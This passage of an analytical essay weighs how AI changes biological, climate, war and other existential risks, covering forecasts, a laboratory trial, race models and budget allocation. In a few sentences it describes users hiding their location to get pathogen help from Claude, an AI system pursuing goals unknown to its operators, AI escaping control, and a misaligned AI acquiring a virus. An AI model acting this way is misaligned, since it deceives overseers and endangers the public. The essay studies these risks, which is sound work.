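Most participants thought AI would not pass this test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, then gave the test to OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had matched the top team by April 2025.

Taken literally, the forecasts then imply a 14% chance of such an epidemic within ten years instead of 3%. But a specialist who learns that AI passed the test so early might reasonably conclude that it measures a less dangerous ability than it seemed to. A model can answer questions about laboratory work without being able to guide a beginner through it.

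Righetti (2025) made a narrower estimate in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, covering only epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. Righetti put the risk at 0.15% a year, rising to 1.0% if AI could both teach the laboratory skills and help plan an attack, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the estimate gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. The increase is about as large as in the survey, but this is weak confirmation because Righetti also worked on the survey.

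### The laboratory trial

A randomized trial tested whether AI's answers help beginners in a real laboratory (described by one of the researchers in METR, 2026). In early 2025, o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether it could help a novice do laboratory work. That summer, the nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 novices for eight weeks of laboratory sessions and let a randomly chosen half use AI as well as the internet.

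*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the full set of core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) in the group with only the internet. These numbers are far too small to show a difference in either direction. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is compatible with a moderate benefit from mid-2025 models, but it makes a fivefold benefit unlikely for this kind of task.

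Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict the results. The median prediction was a success rate of 27% with AI and 12% without. Virologists' predictions were furthest off, at 40% and 30%, and superforecasters' were closest, at 16% and 8%.

Before learning the results, participants gave a median forecast of a 0.3% chance that people would cause a major outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Afterward, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their forecasts, 30 kept theirs the same and nine raised theirs, and the median fell to 0.2%. The median forecast was 0.7% if a future trial were to find that 25% of the AI group succeeded, against 5% of the other group. Participants therefore expected a fivefold gain in laboratory success to raise the risk of an outbreak by much less than fivefold. Laboratory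 skill is only one obstacle to starting an epidemic, and few people want to start one.

The trial is already old by the standards of AI. Participants expected the AI group's success rate to reach only 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030, but forecasters had recently underestimated how fast AI would pass the virology test. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world, and recommends preparing trials with experts, whom AI might help in different ways. A fivefold increase in risk looks too high for the AI of 2025, but the trial can't rule out an increase that large from the AI of 2027.

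### Safeguards, detection and vaccines

In the biosecurity survey, the median specialist put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25% a year if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models private and made their safeguards hard to bypass, and if governments required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would remove almost 90% of the increase caused by AI.

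Part of that protection is already unavailable, because anyone who downloads a model with published weights can remove its safeguards. Having suppliers screen orders for genetic material would still work against people who use such models, so it is a valuable second barrier.

Some people do try to get around safeguards. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) notes that Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude models for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) calls for several layers of defense to be in place before AI-enabled weapons prove effective. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) thinks voluntary safeguards are not enough and wants governments to decide in advance which warning signs should trigger action.

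AI also helps people defend against outbreaks. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), a reprint of a newsletter by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, describes AI as changing how people build systems to detect them. Detecting an outbreak even slightly sooner is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially at first. If cases double every five days, health officials who notice an outbreak ten days sooner face a quarter as many cases. A Harvard report, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), covers detection, response and using AI to build resilience. A country that can contain an outbreak quickly is also a less tempting target for a biological attack.

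AI may help less with vaccines than the acceleration argument suggests, because design is often the quickest step. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorize it until December, after trials in tens of thousands of people. AI could also shorten trials and manufacturing, though probably not to days. A Google DeepMind researcher quoted in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) says the information that AI uses to make a vaccine can also help "create a bioweapon".

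Whether AI raises or lowers the total risk from disease depends on how much it adds to the risk from engineered pathogens and how much it improves detection and treatment. The biorisk experts in the 2022 tournament put the yearly risk of a pathogen killing over 1% of humanity at 0.11% for non-engineered pathogens and 0.14% for engineered ones. If AI doubled the engineered risk, while better detection and treatment halved the risk from every kind of outbreak, the total would fall from 0.25% to about 0.2% a year. If AI instead multiplied the engineered risk by five, with the same halving, the total would rise to about 0.4%. The total would stay the same if AI multiplied the engineered risk by a little under three.

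### Electricity and the climate

AI affects the climate through the electricity data centers use and the emissions it helps people avoid. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centers of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and would use just under 3% in 2030. If that electricity came from the average mix of power stations, it would account for about 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions.

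Most of the research is optimistic about the savings. In *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026) reviewed 1,291 studies, 523 of them on the environment. They classed 82% of these as positive about AI's effects and 8% as negative.

But most of these studies looked at a single use of AI, often one designed to help the environment, such as a smart electricity grid. Among studies of single uses, 92% were positive. Only 11% of the environmental studies considered wider effects on how people and institutions behave, and 53% of those were positive. The review covered work published up to the end of 2024, so it misses much of the recent growth in data centers. Counting favorable studies also doesn't measure how much carbon dioxide AI saves.

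Rebound effects are one reason the wider studies are more pessimistic. Suppose AI cuts the fuel needed for each delivery by 10%, and cheaper delivery leads people to order 15% more. Total fuel use then rises by 3.5%, although a study of a single van would show a saving.

Whether AI raises or lowers emissions overall hardly matters for the timing of advanced AI. If AI changed global emissions by 2% in either direction from now until 2050, the 0.6 °C or so of further warming by then would change by roughly 0.01 °C. AI could affect the climate much more late in the century, by making clean energy cheap or by speeding up economic growth that still relies on coal and gas.

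### How war makes AI more dangerous

A government that expects a war wants stronger AI quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of AI is in use for half as long. Safety researchers then have half the time to study each generation and use it in their own work. Better AI may make up for some of the lost time by making researchers more productive, but safety tests are of little use if the government will deploy a system regardless of the results.

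Rivalry also makes developers more secretive. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to hamper public debate about the risks and to make it much harder for the United States and China to work together on safety research. If an American laboratory discovers that a common training method produces deceptive systems, it may hide the finding to protect its lead, and a Chinese laboratory may keep using the method.

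Wars between smaller powers, civil wars and proxy wars could have similar effects. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that armies under pressure may deploy AI before testing it properly and give it riskier permissions, such as access to secret data or the power to act without human approval. In a long war, a fragile state might use AI to replace officials who have died or fled, including those who would have supervised the AI. If a system got out of control in a war zone, outsiders might not notice, might not be able to tell what caused the damage, and might have no safe way to reach the machines and shut them down.

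The same paper gives reasons to expect the opposite. A weapon that behaves unpredictably can lose a battle, so armed forces may become more careful in wartime and prefer slower, more reliable systems. Making AI safe may reduce its performance only slightly, and satellite images could make events in war zones easier to see. War may also add little to the pressure that commercial competition already creates. The paper describes this part as its most speculative and doesn't estimate the risk, which also depends on smaller powers obtaining highly capable AI.

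A commander's caution probably protects better against obvious failures than hidden ones. An army will soon stop using a drone that attacks its own side. But if a system performs well in battle while pursuing goals its operators don't know about, they get no such warning, and may give it more permissions because of its success.

The evidence is stronger that small wars can lead to large ones. There were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. Kempkey and colleagues model escalation as a chain in which great powers join a conflict on opposite sides, pressure between them builds, and diplomacy fails. Suppose, purely for illustration, that great powers join on opposite sides in 10% of conflicts, pressure builds in 20% of those cases, and diplomats defuse 99% of the resulting confrontations. The chance that a given conflict leads to a great-power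 war is then 0.02%. If AI shortens the time for decisions and diplomats succeed only 98% of the time, the chance doubles to 0.04%. When diplomacy almost always works, a decline too small to notice in practice can therefore make great-power war much more likely.

### A race that danger does not slow

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) explains why even a very large risk might not make governments slow down. The reasoning is easiest to see in a simplified version of the paper's model.

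Suppose two governments are racing, and the first to deploy AGI wins a prize worth V, while the other gets nothing. With probability p, the AGI causes a catastrophe that costs each government D, whoever deployed it. Deploying first is worth

(1 − p)V − pD.

If the rival is certain to deploy when a government waits, waiting is worth −pD. Deploying carries the same expected loss but adds a 1 − p chance of gaining V, so it is better by (1 − p)V however large D is. With p at 50%, V at 100 and D at 1,000, deploying is worth −450 and waiting −500. Each government therefore deploys, although both would be better off if neither did. Tan expects smaller AI disasters to have no effect on the race either, because they do not reduce the prize. Tan proposes making whoever deploys unsafe AI pay for the damage and sharing the prize with the loser.

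The result depends on the rival being certain to deploy. Let r be the chance that the rival holds back if this government does. Waiting is then worth −(1 − r)pD, and it is the better choice if

r > (1 − p)V / (pD).

In the example, r has to be above 10%. If the catastrophe is ten times as harmful, r only has to be above 1%, so the size of the danger matters.

How a government judges r is therefore crucial. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that other governments can influence a rival's decision to race, and Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. But governments on the brink of war expect little restraint from each other. Even without fighting, a crisis over Taiwan could lower r enough to start a race that neither side wanted.

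### Counting each catastrophe once

Adding up forecasters' estimates for separate dangers can make the total too high, because forecasters disagree about which disasters belong under AI. Suppose the risk by 2100 is 1% from epidemics that don't involve AI, 2% from epidemics that do, and 5% from AI in other ways. A biologist might then report 3% and an AI researcher 7%. The sum is 10%, but the true total is about 8%, because both estimates include the epidemics that involve AI.

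A total can include a war over AGI twice in the same way, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat nuclear instability as an AI risk.

One way to divide the risk is to compare the world with AI to the same world without it. By that method, AI that passed the virology test would account for 80% of the 1.5% yearly risk in the biosecurity survey. But the epidemics that AI would add also require modern laboratory technology. Most of the 1.5% would disappear without it, so the same method could assign nearly all of the risk to laboratory technology. The comparison is useful for working out what a policy could prevent, but shares calculated this way can add up to more than 100%.

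Calling an AI-assisted epidemic a biological disaster can distort both arguments about AI. Better safeguards on AI models might have prevented the epidemic, but the label makes it look like a danger that might strike before AI becomes a problem, and so like a reason to put off AI safety work. The label also adds the epidemic to the background risk, which makes it look like a reason to build advanced AI sooner.

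### Background risk that comes from AI

Suppose AI raises the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens fivefold, from the tournament experts' 0.01% a year to 0.05%. The background hazard from pathogens and nuclear weapons then rises from about 0.02% to 0.06% a year. If safety research removes 10% of AI risk each year, the AI risk that people should accept under the timing formula would rise from 0.2% to 0.6%. The added danger would therefore count as a reason to hurry, even though AI caused it.

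The formula is wrong here because faster progress also brings the weaker but dangerous systems sooner. Suppose AI that helps attackers will arrive in five years, and advanced AI that removes the danger will arrive in fifteen. People then face the extra 0.04% risk a year for ten years. If faster progress brings both dates forward by three years, they still face it for ten years, so faster progress doesn't reduce this part of the risk.

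Once AI can help attackers, reaching advanced AI sooner shortens the time people remain exposed to that danger. But safeguards can reduce the danger during those years without adding to AI risk, and the biosecurity specialists expected safeguards to remove most of it.

Rushing to build advanced AI could also make nuclear war more likely. If the background existential risk is 0.02% a year, reaching advanced AI ten years sooner avoids at most 0.2 percentage points of that risk. The tournament's nuclear experts thought that one nuclear catastrophe in 15 would end in extinction. If they are right, a race that raised the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by three percentage points would cancel the whole benefit, even if it had no effect on AI risk.

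### Preventing war as a way to reduce AI risk

If fear of war makes AI more dangerous, anything that lowers the chance of war also reduces AI risk. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a severe crisis between the great powers before advanced AI arrives, and AI risk is 20% without such a crisis and 30% with one. The overall AI risk is then 23%. Halving the chance of a crisis lowers it by 1.5 percentage points, to 21.5%.

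The direct reduction in existential risk is much smaller. At the experts' estimate of 0.007% a year, the risk that nuclear weapons cause human extinction over the next twenty years is about 0.14%, so halving it lowers it by 0.07 percentage points. Nobody has measured how much a crisis would raise AI risk, and ten percentage points is only a guess. But even if a crisis raised AI risk by one point, halving the chance of a crisis would lower AI risk by 0.15 points, about twice the direct reduction.

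This reasoning applies best to crises that stop short of war, because they leave the chip factories running and give both governments a reason to hurry. A war over Taiwan might slow AI development by cutting off the supply of chips, which would give safety researchers more time.

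## How to divide effort between AI safety and other risks

Preventing one catastrophe is worth less if another is likely to happen anyway. This is the sound part of the pre-emption argument, and simple arithmetic shows how much it should affect how we divide money and people between AI safety and other risks.

### How risks combine

To get through a century, humanity has to survive every danger in it. If the dangers are independent, the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each:

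P = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the separate risks. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel put the risk of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 10% from AI and 15% from any cause, if AI progress is rapid. The chance of avoiding every such catastrophe is then 85%. Since 0.90 × 0.944 = 0.85, the other dangers together come to about 5.6%.

Removing AI risk would raise the chance of survival from 85% to 94.4%, a gain of 9.4 percentage points. Removing all the other dangers would raise it to 90%, a gain of 5 points. Without the other dangers, removing AI risk would gain 10 points, so the other dangers reduce the value of AI safety work by about 6%.

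The calculation is only an illustration. The medians come from separate questions, so together they may not reflect any one expert's views. They also assume rapid AI progress. The product rule fits extinction better than other global catastrophes, because extinction can happen only once. Most global catastrophes would leave survivors, so humanity could suffer two, and preventing one would save hundreds of millions of lives even if the other still happened.

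### Why a larger risk deserves extra weight

An appendix to Ord's *The Precipice* explains that when one risk is twice as large as another, removing it can be more than twice as valuable. Independent risks of 10% and 20% together give a 28% chance of catastrophe. Removing the 10% risk lowers the total by 8 percentage points, to 20%. Removing the 20% risk lowers it by 18 points, to 10%, which is 2.25 times the reduction.

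The same applies to small reductions. Cutting r₁ by x raises the chance of survival by x(1 − r₂), because the cut only helps if humanity also survives the other danger. A cut in the larger risk therefore helps more than an equal cut in the smaller one, since humanity is more likely to survive the smaller risk. If the risks are 20% and 1%, a one-point cut in the larger is worth about 24% more than a one-point cut in the smaller, and if they are 10% and 1%, it is worth 10% more. On the panel's figures, a one-point cut in AI risk is worth only 5% more than a one-point cut in the rest.

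The effect is large only for people who think catastrophe is likely. The AI Futures Project has estimated a 75% chance of an AI catastrophe if development proceeds at full speed. If the other dangers total 5.6%, reducing AI risk by one percentage point would then be worth almost four times as much as reducing the others by one point.

### Splitting a budget

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out the best way to divide a fixed budget among independent risks. Let s be the chance of surviving a risk without any spending, and let a be the amount by which spending the whole budget on it would raise that chance. If a share v of the budget goes to the risk, the chance of surviving it is s + av. A small extra share Δ then multiplies the overall chance of survival by

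1 + Δ/(s/a + v).

The next dollar should therefore go to the risk with the lowest s/a + v. The money goes first to the risk with the lowest s/a. Once that risk's s/a + v reaches the next lowest, the two share the money.

Suppose the whole budget could lower either AI risk or the other dangers by 5 percentage points. With the panel's figures, the ratio is then 18 for AI and 18.9 for the rest, and the best split gives AI 94% of the money. But if the same budget could lower the other dangers by 5.5 points, the best split gives AI only 9%. Although AI risk is almost twice as large, a 10% larger reduction for the same money is enough to shift most of the budget to the other dangers.

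The split is so sensitive because the model assumes that the last dollar reduces risk as much as the first, which Elga and colleagues concede is unrealistic. A better assumption may be that each doubling of spending on a danger lowers its risk by the same proportion. The next dollar then removes an amount of risk proportional to r/v, where r is the remaining risk and v is now the amount already spent on that danger. The best split makes r/v equal for every danger, so each receives money in proportion to its size, and AI gets about 64% on the panel's figures. According to the discussion notes *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, Ord recommends the same split when the risks are equally tractable or when nobody knows which is more tractable. He adds that individuals and small groups will probably do best by concentrating on a single risk.

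Elga and colleagues also tested how well people divide such a budget. In their first experiment, 783 Americans imagined running an organization with $100 million to spend on three existential risks. Participants spread the money too evenly. On a scale from 0 (everything on one risk) to 1.10 (an equal three-way split), their allocations averaged 1.03, while the best allocations averaged 0.83. They rightly gave more to risks that money could reduce cheaply, but responded far too little to the chance of surviving each one.

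Two other groups saw the same problems described in terms of survival rather than disaster. One of them also saw how many times higher the chance of surviving each risk would be if the whole budget were spent on that risk. Neither group did better. Elga and colleagues suggest instead showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labeled with its effect on overall risk.

The experiments included chances of survival as low as 1%, where ignoring the size of a risk is a serious mistake. For real risks of 10% or less, the same mistake does little harm as long as people get the relative costs right. Officials might also do better than the participants, who were members of the public.

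*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* reports on a game of 100 rounds. In each round, players faced a 2.5%, 5% or 10% risk of losing everything they had earned and being shut out of further earnings. A small payment halved that round's risk, and another small payment halved it again. At 10%, the first payment removes 5 percentage points of risk and the second only 2.5, so a player should stop paying once the next cut is worth less than it costs. As the title indicates, players did not invest in the best way.

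### When risks go together

Existential risks may share causes, such as incompetent governments, and Ord expects most pairs of them to have some positive correlation. He recommends checking any conclusion under three assumptions: that the risks are independent, that they overlap as much as possible, and that they never occur together. The table shows the results under each assumption for an AI risk of 10% and other risks of 5.6%.

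| How the risks overlap | Total risk | Gain from removing AI risk | Gain from removing the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the same future | 15.6% | 10 points | 5.6 points |
| Independent | 15% | 9.4 points | 5 points |
| As much as possible | 10% | 4.4 points | None |

In the last row, the other catastrophes happen only in futures where AI would cause one too, so preventing only the others gains nothing. Work on the shared causes of both could gain the full 10 points. A strong positive correlation therefore weakens the case for working on any single danger, including AI, and strengthens the case for working on shared causes.

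One danger can also cause another. The reference entry *compound existential risk* gives the example of climate change raising international tensions, which set off an AI race. Climate change would get little of the budget if we counted only the deaths it causes directly. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* objects to the common practice of dividing the field into nearly separate causes, such as AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The objection is fair, but a funder still has to compare projects. A practical solution is to credit each project with all the risk it removes, including risks in other categories.

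### Thorstad's argument

The value of preventing a catastrophe now also depends on the risks in later centuries. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad assumes that every century has the same value and the same risk r of extinction. Humanity can then expect (1 − r)/r further centuries, which is 4 if the risk is 20% a century and 999 if it is 0.1%.

Surviving this century is therefore worth much less if later centuries are dangerous too. Lowering this century's risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth half a year of humanity's existence if the risk is 20% in every century, but 50 years if it is 0.2%. So people who think humanity is in great danger have less reason to value a given reduction in risk, unless they expect the danger to pass.

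Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, recalculates an earlier estimate of the cost-effectiveness of biosecurity. The original estimate assumed a $250 billion program that lowers the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1% of its current level. At the highest estimate of that risk, the program would cost between 13 cents and $5 per year of life saved. When Thorstad includes a 20% extinction risk per century from all causes, the cost rises to $50–200. If the program lowers the risk only in this century, the cost is $250–1,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

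If the future will be dangerous, reducing existential risk now is worth less. This seriously challenges the claim that existential risk matters far more than poverty or disease. It has much less bearing on the choice between AI safety and pandemic prevention, because a dangerous future lowers the value of both. Cutting this century's extinction risk by one percentage point adds the same expected value to the future whether the risk removed is from AI or from pathogens.

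In Thorstad's model, lasting reductions in risk are worth more than temporary ones. Suppose AI carries a one-time risk of 10%, and all other dangers add up to 1% a century forever. Humanity can then expect about 90 more centuries. Removing the AI risk would raise this to about 100, while permanently halving the other dangers instead would raise it to about 180. But Thorstad doubts that anyone today can do much about risks in the distant future, since a few careless generations could undo many generations of careful work.

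### Could AI end the time of perils?

The usual reply to Thorstad is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will later fall. Thorstad agrees that this could rescue the case for reducing existential risk if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. In one example, the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period and 0.1% a century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is then worth 16 centuries of human life if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten, and 0.1 if it lasts fifty.

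*High risk, low reward* compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they would do better to enjoy the time they have.

Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting humanity to become safer are too weak. For example, a united humanity might care more about existential risk than separate countries do. But several countries already have at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting would make their governments responsible for at most twenty times as many people. Even if concern for safety rose in proportion, Thorstad thinks risk would fall far less than the hypothesis requires.

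Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, because it raises too many separate questions. The idea has some merit. He worries that each new generation has to choose safety again, and an AI system could in principle keep to the same policy for thousands of years. It could also inspect every laboratory and missile base continuously. But a government that controlled such a system could also keep itself in power permanently, which would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

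Even a small chance that AI would bring lasting safety greatly changes the calculation. Suppose the risk will be 1% a century without such an AI, and there is a 10% chance that AI will lower it to 0.01%. Humanity can then expect 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 9,999, or about 1,090 further centuries, which is eleven times as many as without that chance. More than nine-tenths of them come from the case where AI lowers the risk.

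*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* also starts from how large the future could be, and mentions an estimate of 10⁵² future people. A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism* complains that Thorstad pays too little attention to uncertainty about which model is right. Thorstad does discuss that uncertainty, but concludes that if earlier calculations missed several important factors, later ones have probably missed others, so nobody should put much trust in the results. I think the commenter is right that a single fixed risk is a poor summary of what we know. But someone who relies on a small chance of an enormous future should be willing to defend their estimate of that chance, since nearly all the value in the calculation depends on it.

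### From the size of a risk to its priority

A large risk isn't always the best one to work on. Many people in effective altruism judge a cause by its importance, its tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring) and its neglectedness (how little effort it already receives). According to the discussion notes on Ord's chapter, he explains these factors but doesn't show how to measure them. Nobody has good figures for how much a million dollars lowers the risk from AI or from engineered pathogens.

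Extra effort tends to achieve more on a neglected danger because the easiest work usually gets done first. If dangers are ranked by risk divided by funding, one with a tenth of the risk and a hundredth of the funding of another should take priority over it.

Timing also matters. Ord gives extra priority to risks that are soon, sudden or sharp. Sooner risks leave less time and fewer people to deal with them, sudden ones leave no time to respond once they begin, and sharp ones arrive without smaller disasters as a warning. Climate change is none of these. Nuclear war is sudden and could happen tomorrow. Advanced AI may be soon and sudden, but it probably isn't entirely sharp, since the 2026 panel thought a smaller AI disaster was more likely than not by 2050. Assuming one happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. If advanced AI arrives in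 2027 or 2028, as some forecasters think it may, the warning could easily come too late.

### Does AI come first?

A common argument for putting AI first is that making AI safe would help with every later danger, while failing would make the other dangers irrelevant. The second half of this argument applies to any existential catastrophe, since a pandemic that killed everyone would also make AI risk irrelevant.

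The argument that safe AI would protect humanity from other dangers applies only to dangers that come after advanced AI. A safe AI built in 2035 can't undo a nuclear war in 2030. To reach any lasting safety AI might bring, humanity has to survive both the earlier danger and AI itself. The chance of surviving both is the product of the chances of surviving each, so cutting either risk by one percentage point helps by about the same amount.

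The case for prioritizing AI safety over work on later dangers depends on whether AI arrives and how much it would help with those dangers. The table compares the value of cutting an assumed 20% AI risk by one percentage point with the value of cutting a small, later risk by the same amount. If AI progress stalls, people never face the AI risk, but they also get no help from AI with the later dangers.

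| Chance that AI stalls | One point off AI risk | One point off a later risk, if AI would remove 90% of it | One point off a later risk, if AI would remove none of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

The middle row matches experts' estimate of a 20% chance that AGI will not arrive this century. If it doesn't arrive, work on the later danger keeps its full value. If it does, there is an 80% chance that it doesn't cause a catastrophe, and the work then helps only with the tenth of the danger that AI would leave. The work therefore keeps 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.10, or about 0.26, of its full value, and AI safety is worth about three times as much per point. If AI would not help with the later danger, the two are worth about the same.

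So it is reasonable to put AI ahead of dangers that are decades away and that AI could largely remove, such as a future form of biotechnology. But AI's potential to remove dangers later is a poor reason not to guard against a pandemic or a nuclear war in the next five years. Work on those two dangers also saves lives in disasters from which humanity would recover, a benefit not included in the table.

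### How the field divides its effort

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed the leaders and researchers they had invited, and 59 agreed to publish their answers. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 at 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Some thought disempowerment would not necessarily be a disaster if human values survived. The median year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025, including physical ones.

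The organizers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average was +0.78 for the use of AI by a small group to seize power, for example to create a permanent dictatorship, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. The average was +0.51 for making the long-term future better, beyond ensuring survival. It was −0.14 for takeover by a misaligned AI, mostly because respondents who expected AGI after 2032 wanted less work on it.

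When asked which kinds of work most needed significantly more resources, respondents favored advocacy, policy and US-China relations. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14 options. They may still have thought it important, since the question was about additional resources and technical research may already have had more than the other fields.

One critic objected that the summit's guests came from a fairly narrow group, and that influential essays promoting work on human power grabs had circulated among them beforehand. An organizer replied that many had probably answered before reading the essays. The critic also noted that the question was ambiguous, since respondents could assume either a fixed budget, where more for one danger means less for another, or a larger budget that allows more for all of them. An average of −0.14 is too close to zero to be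 strong evidence either way.

Differences in spending between causes are much larger. A commenter on *The case for reducing existential risk* cites over $300 billion a year for climate change. Ord's estimate of $100 million for work specifically on existential risk in 2020 is about a three-thousandth of that. In *The Precipice*, he also noted that the body overseeing the international ban on biological weapons had an annual budget of only $1.4 million. AI safety spending is hard to measure, because companies do much of the work themselves and some of it also improves their products.

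Suppose AI safety now receives $3 billion a year and climate change $300 billion. Ord put the existential risk from AI at a hundred times that from climate change. By the r/v rule, another dollar for AI safety would then remove 10,000 times as much existential risk as another dollar for climate change. But most climate spending goes on clean energy and on preventing floods, heat deaths and crop failures that would fall far short of ending humanity. That is a strong reason not to count all $300 billion as spending on existential risk, and it means the comparison is no reason to cut climate spending.

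### Does worry about one danger crowd out another?

The pre-emption argument assumes that attention to AI reduces attention to other dangers. Judging by the forecasts in the 2022 tournament, people who are more concerned about one danger also seem to be more concerned about others. But this compares different people, so it doesn't show what happens when someone who already worries about nuclear war starts to worry about AI.

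In the budget experiments, people who saw three dangers side by side divided the money too evenly, rather than spending too much on the most alarming one. A government ministry may behave differently, because it usually considers one danger at a time and responds to whatever is in the news.

AI safety may be shorter of skilled people than of money, as the summit's guests broadly agreed in their essays. A machine-learning engineer who joins an AI safety team would probably not otherwise have negotiated missile treaties, so other fields lose little. But a biosecurity expert or diplomat who moves to AI leaves a gap. The respondents most wanted to expand policy, advocacy and relations with China, where the same people could work on nuclear weapons or pandemics. Growth in these areas is therefore likely to take more people away from work on other risks than growth in technical research would.

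### Measures that reduce several risks

Governments and funders don't always have to choose between dangers, because some measures reduce more than one. Better communication between great powers is one of the clearest examples. Wiblin and colleagues recount that Kennedy and Khrushchev struggled to communicate during the Cuban missile crisis, with dangerously long delays. The two countries set up a direct line the following year. Nuclear specialists expected six policies, including a secure crisis line, to halve nuclear risk together, but that estimate doesn't show how much the line would achieve alone. Such a line could also let one government explain that an AI system had escaped its control before the other mistook the system's actions for an attack, though no crisis has yet tested that use.

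Avoiding war between great powers could reduce existential risk by more than the estimated risk from nuclear weapons. Ord guessed that about a tenth of existential risk over the next century would disappear if people knew that the great powers would not fight each other. A tenth of his one-in-six total is about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for nuclear war itself. Most of the difference comes from the way the threat of war increases other dangers, such as by putting pressure on countries to build weapons or AI in a hurry. Ord describes his figure as imprecise, but even a quarter of it would exceed his estimates for nuclear war and climate change combined.

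Pathogen safeguards also work against several dangers. Screening orders for genetic material can stop a terrorist, with or without an AI adviser, or a misaligned AI trying to obtain a virus through an unwitting customer. The biosecurity specialists forecast that screening and AI safeguards together would remove almost 90% of the added risk, but they did not measure this effect, and their estimate covers only human-caused epidemics.

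Laboratory safety needs attention whatever happens with AI. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped through a badly maintained pipe at a British research site licensed to handle high-risk pathogens, and caused an outbreak among livestock. The authorities renewed the site's license after repairs, and the virus leaked again two weeks later. Stricter inspections would reduce accidents now, and would matter more if AI led many more laboratories to work with dangerous viruses.

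Protecting power grids, water systems and other infrastructure from cyberattack could reduce the harm from AI, war and pandemics. The 2026 panel most often expected a major AI disaster to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into such systems. A grid that can withstand both would also be harder for an enemy to shut down in a war and easier to keep running when a pandemic keeps engineers at home.

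A measure that cuts three risks by 0.1 percentage points each is worth about as much as one that cuts a single risk by 0.3 points, so breadth adds no value of its own. Ord generally prefers targeted work because broad improvements, such as education and peace, already receive far more money. Crisis hotlines between governments and screening orders for genetic material are attractive partly because they are specific and cheap enough to compete with targeted work on AI, even without counting their benefits for other risks.
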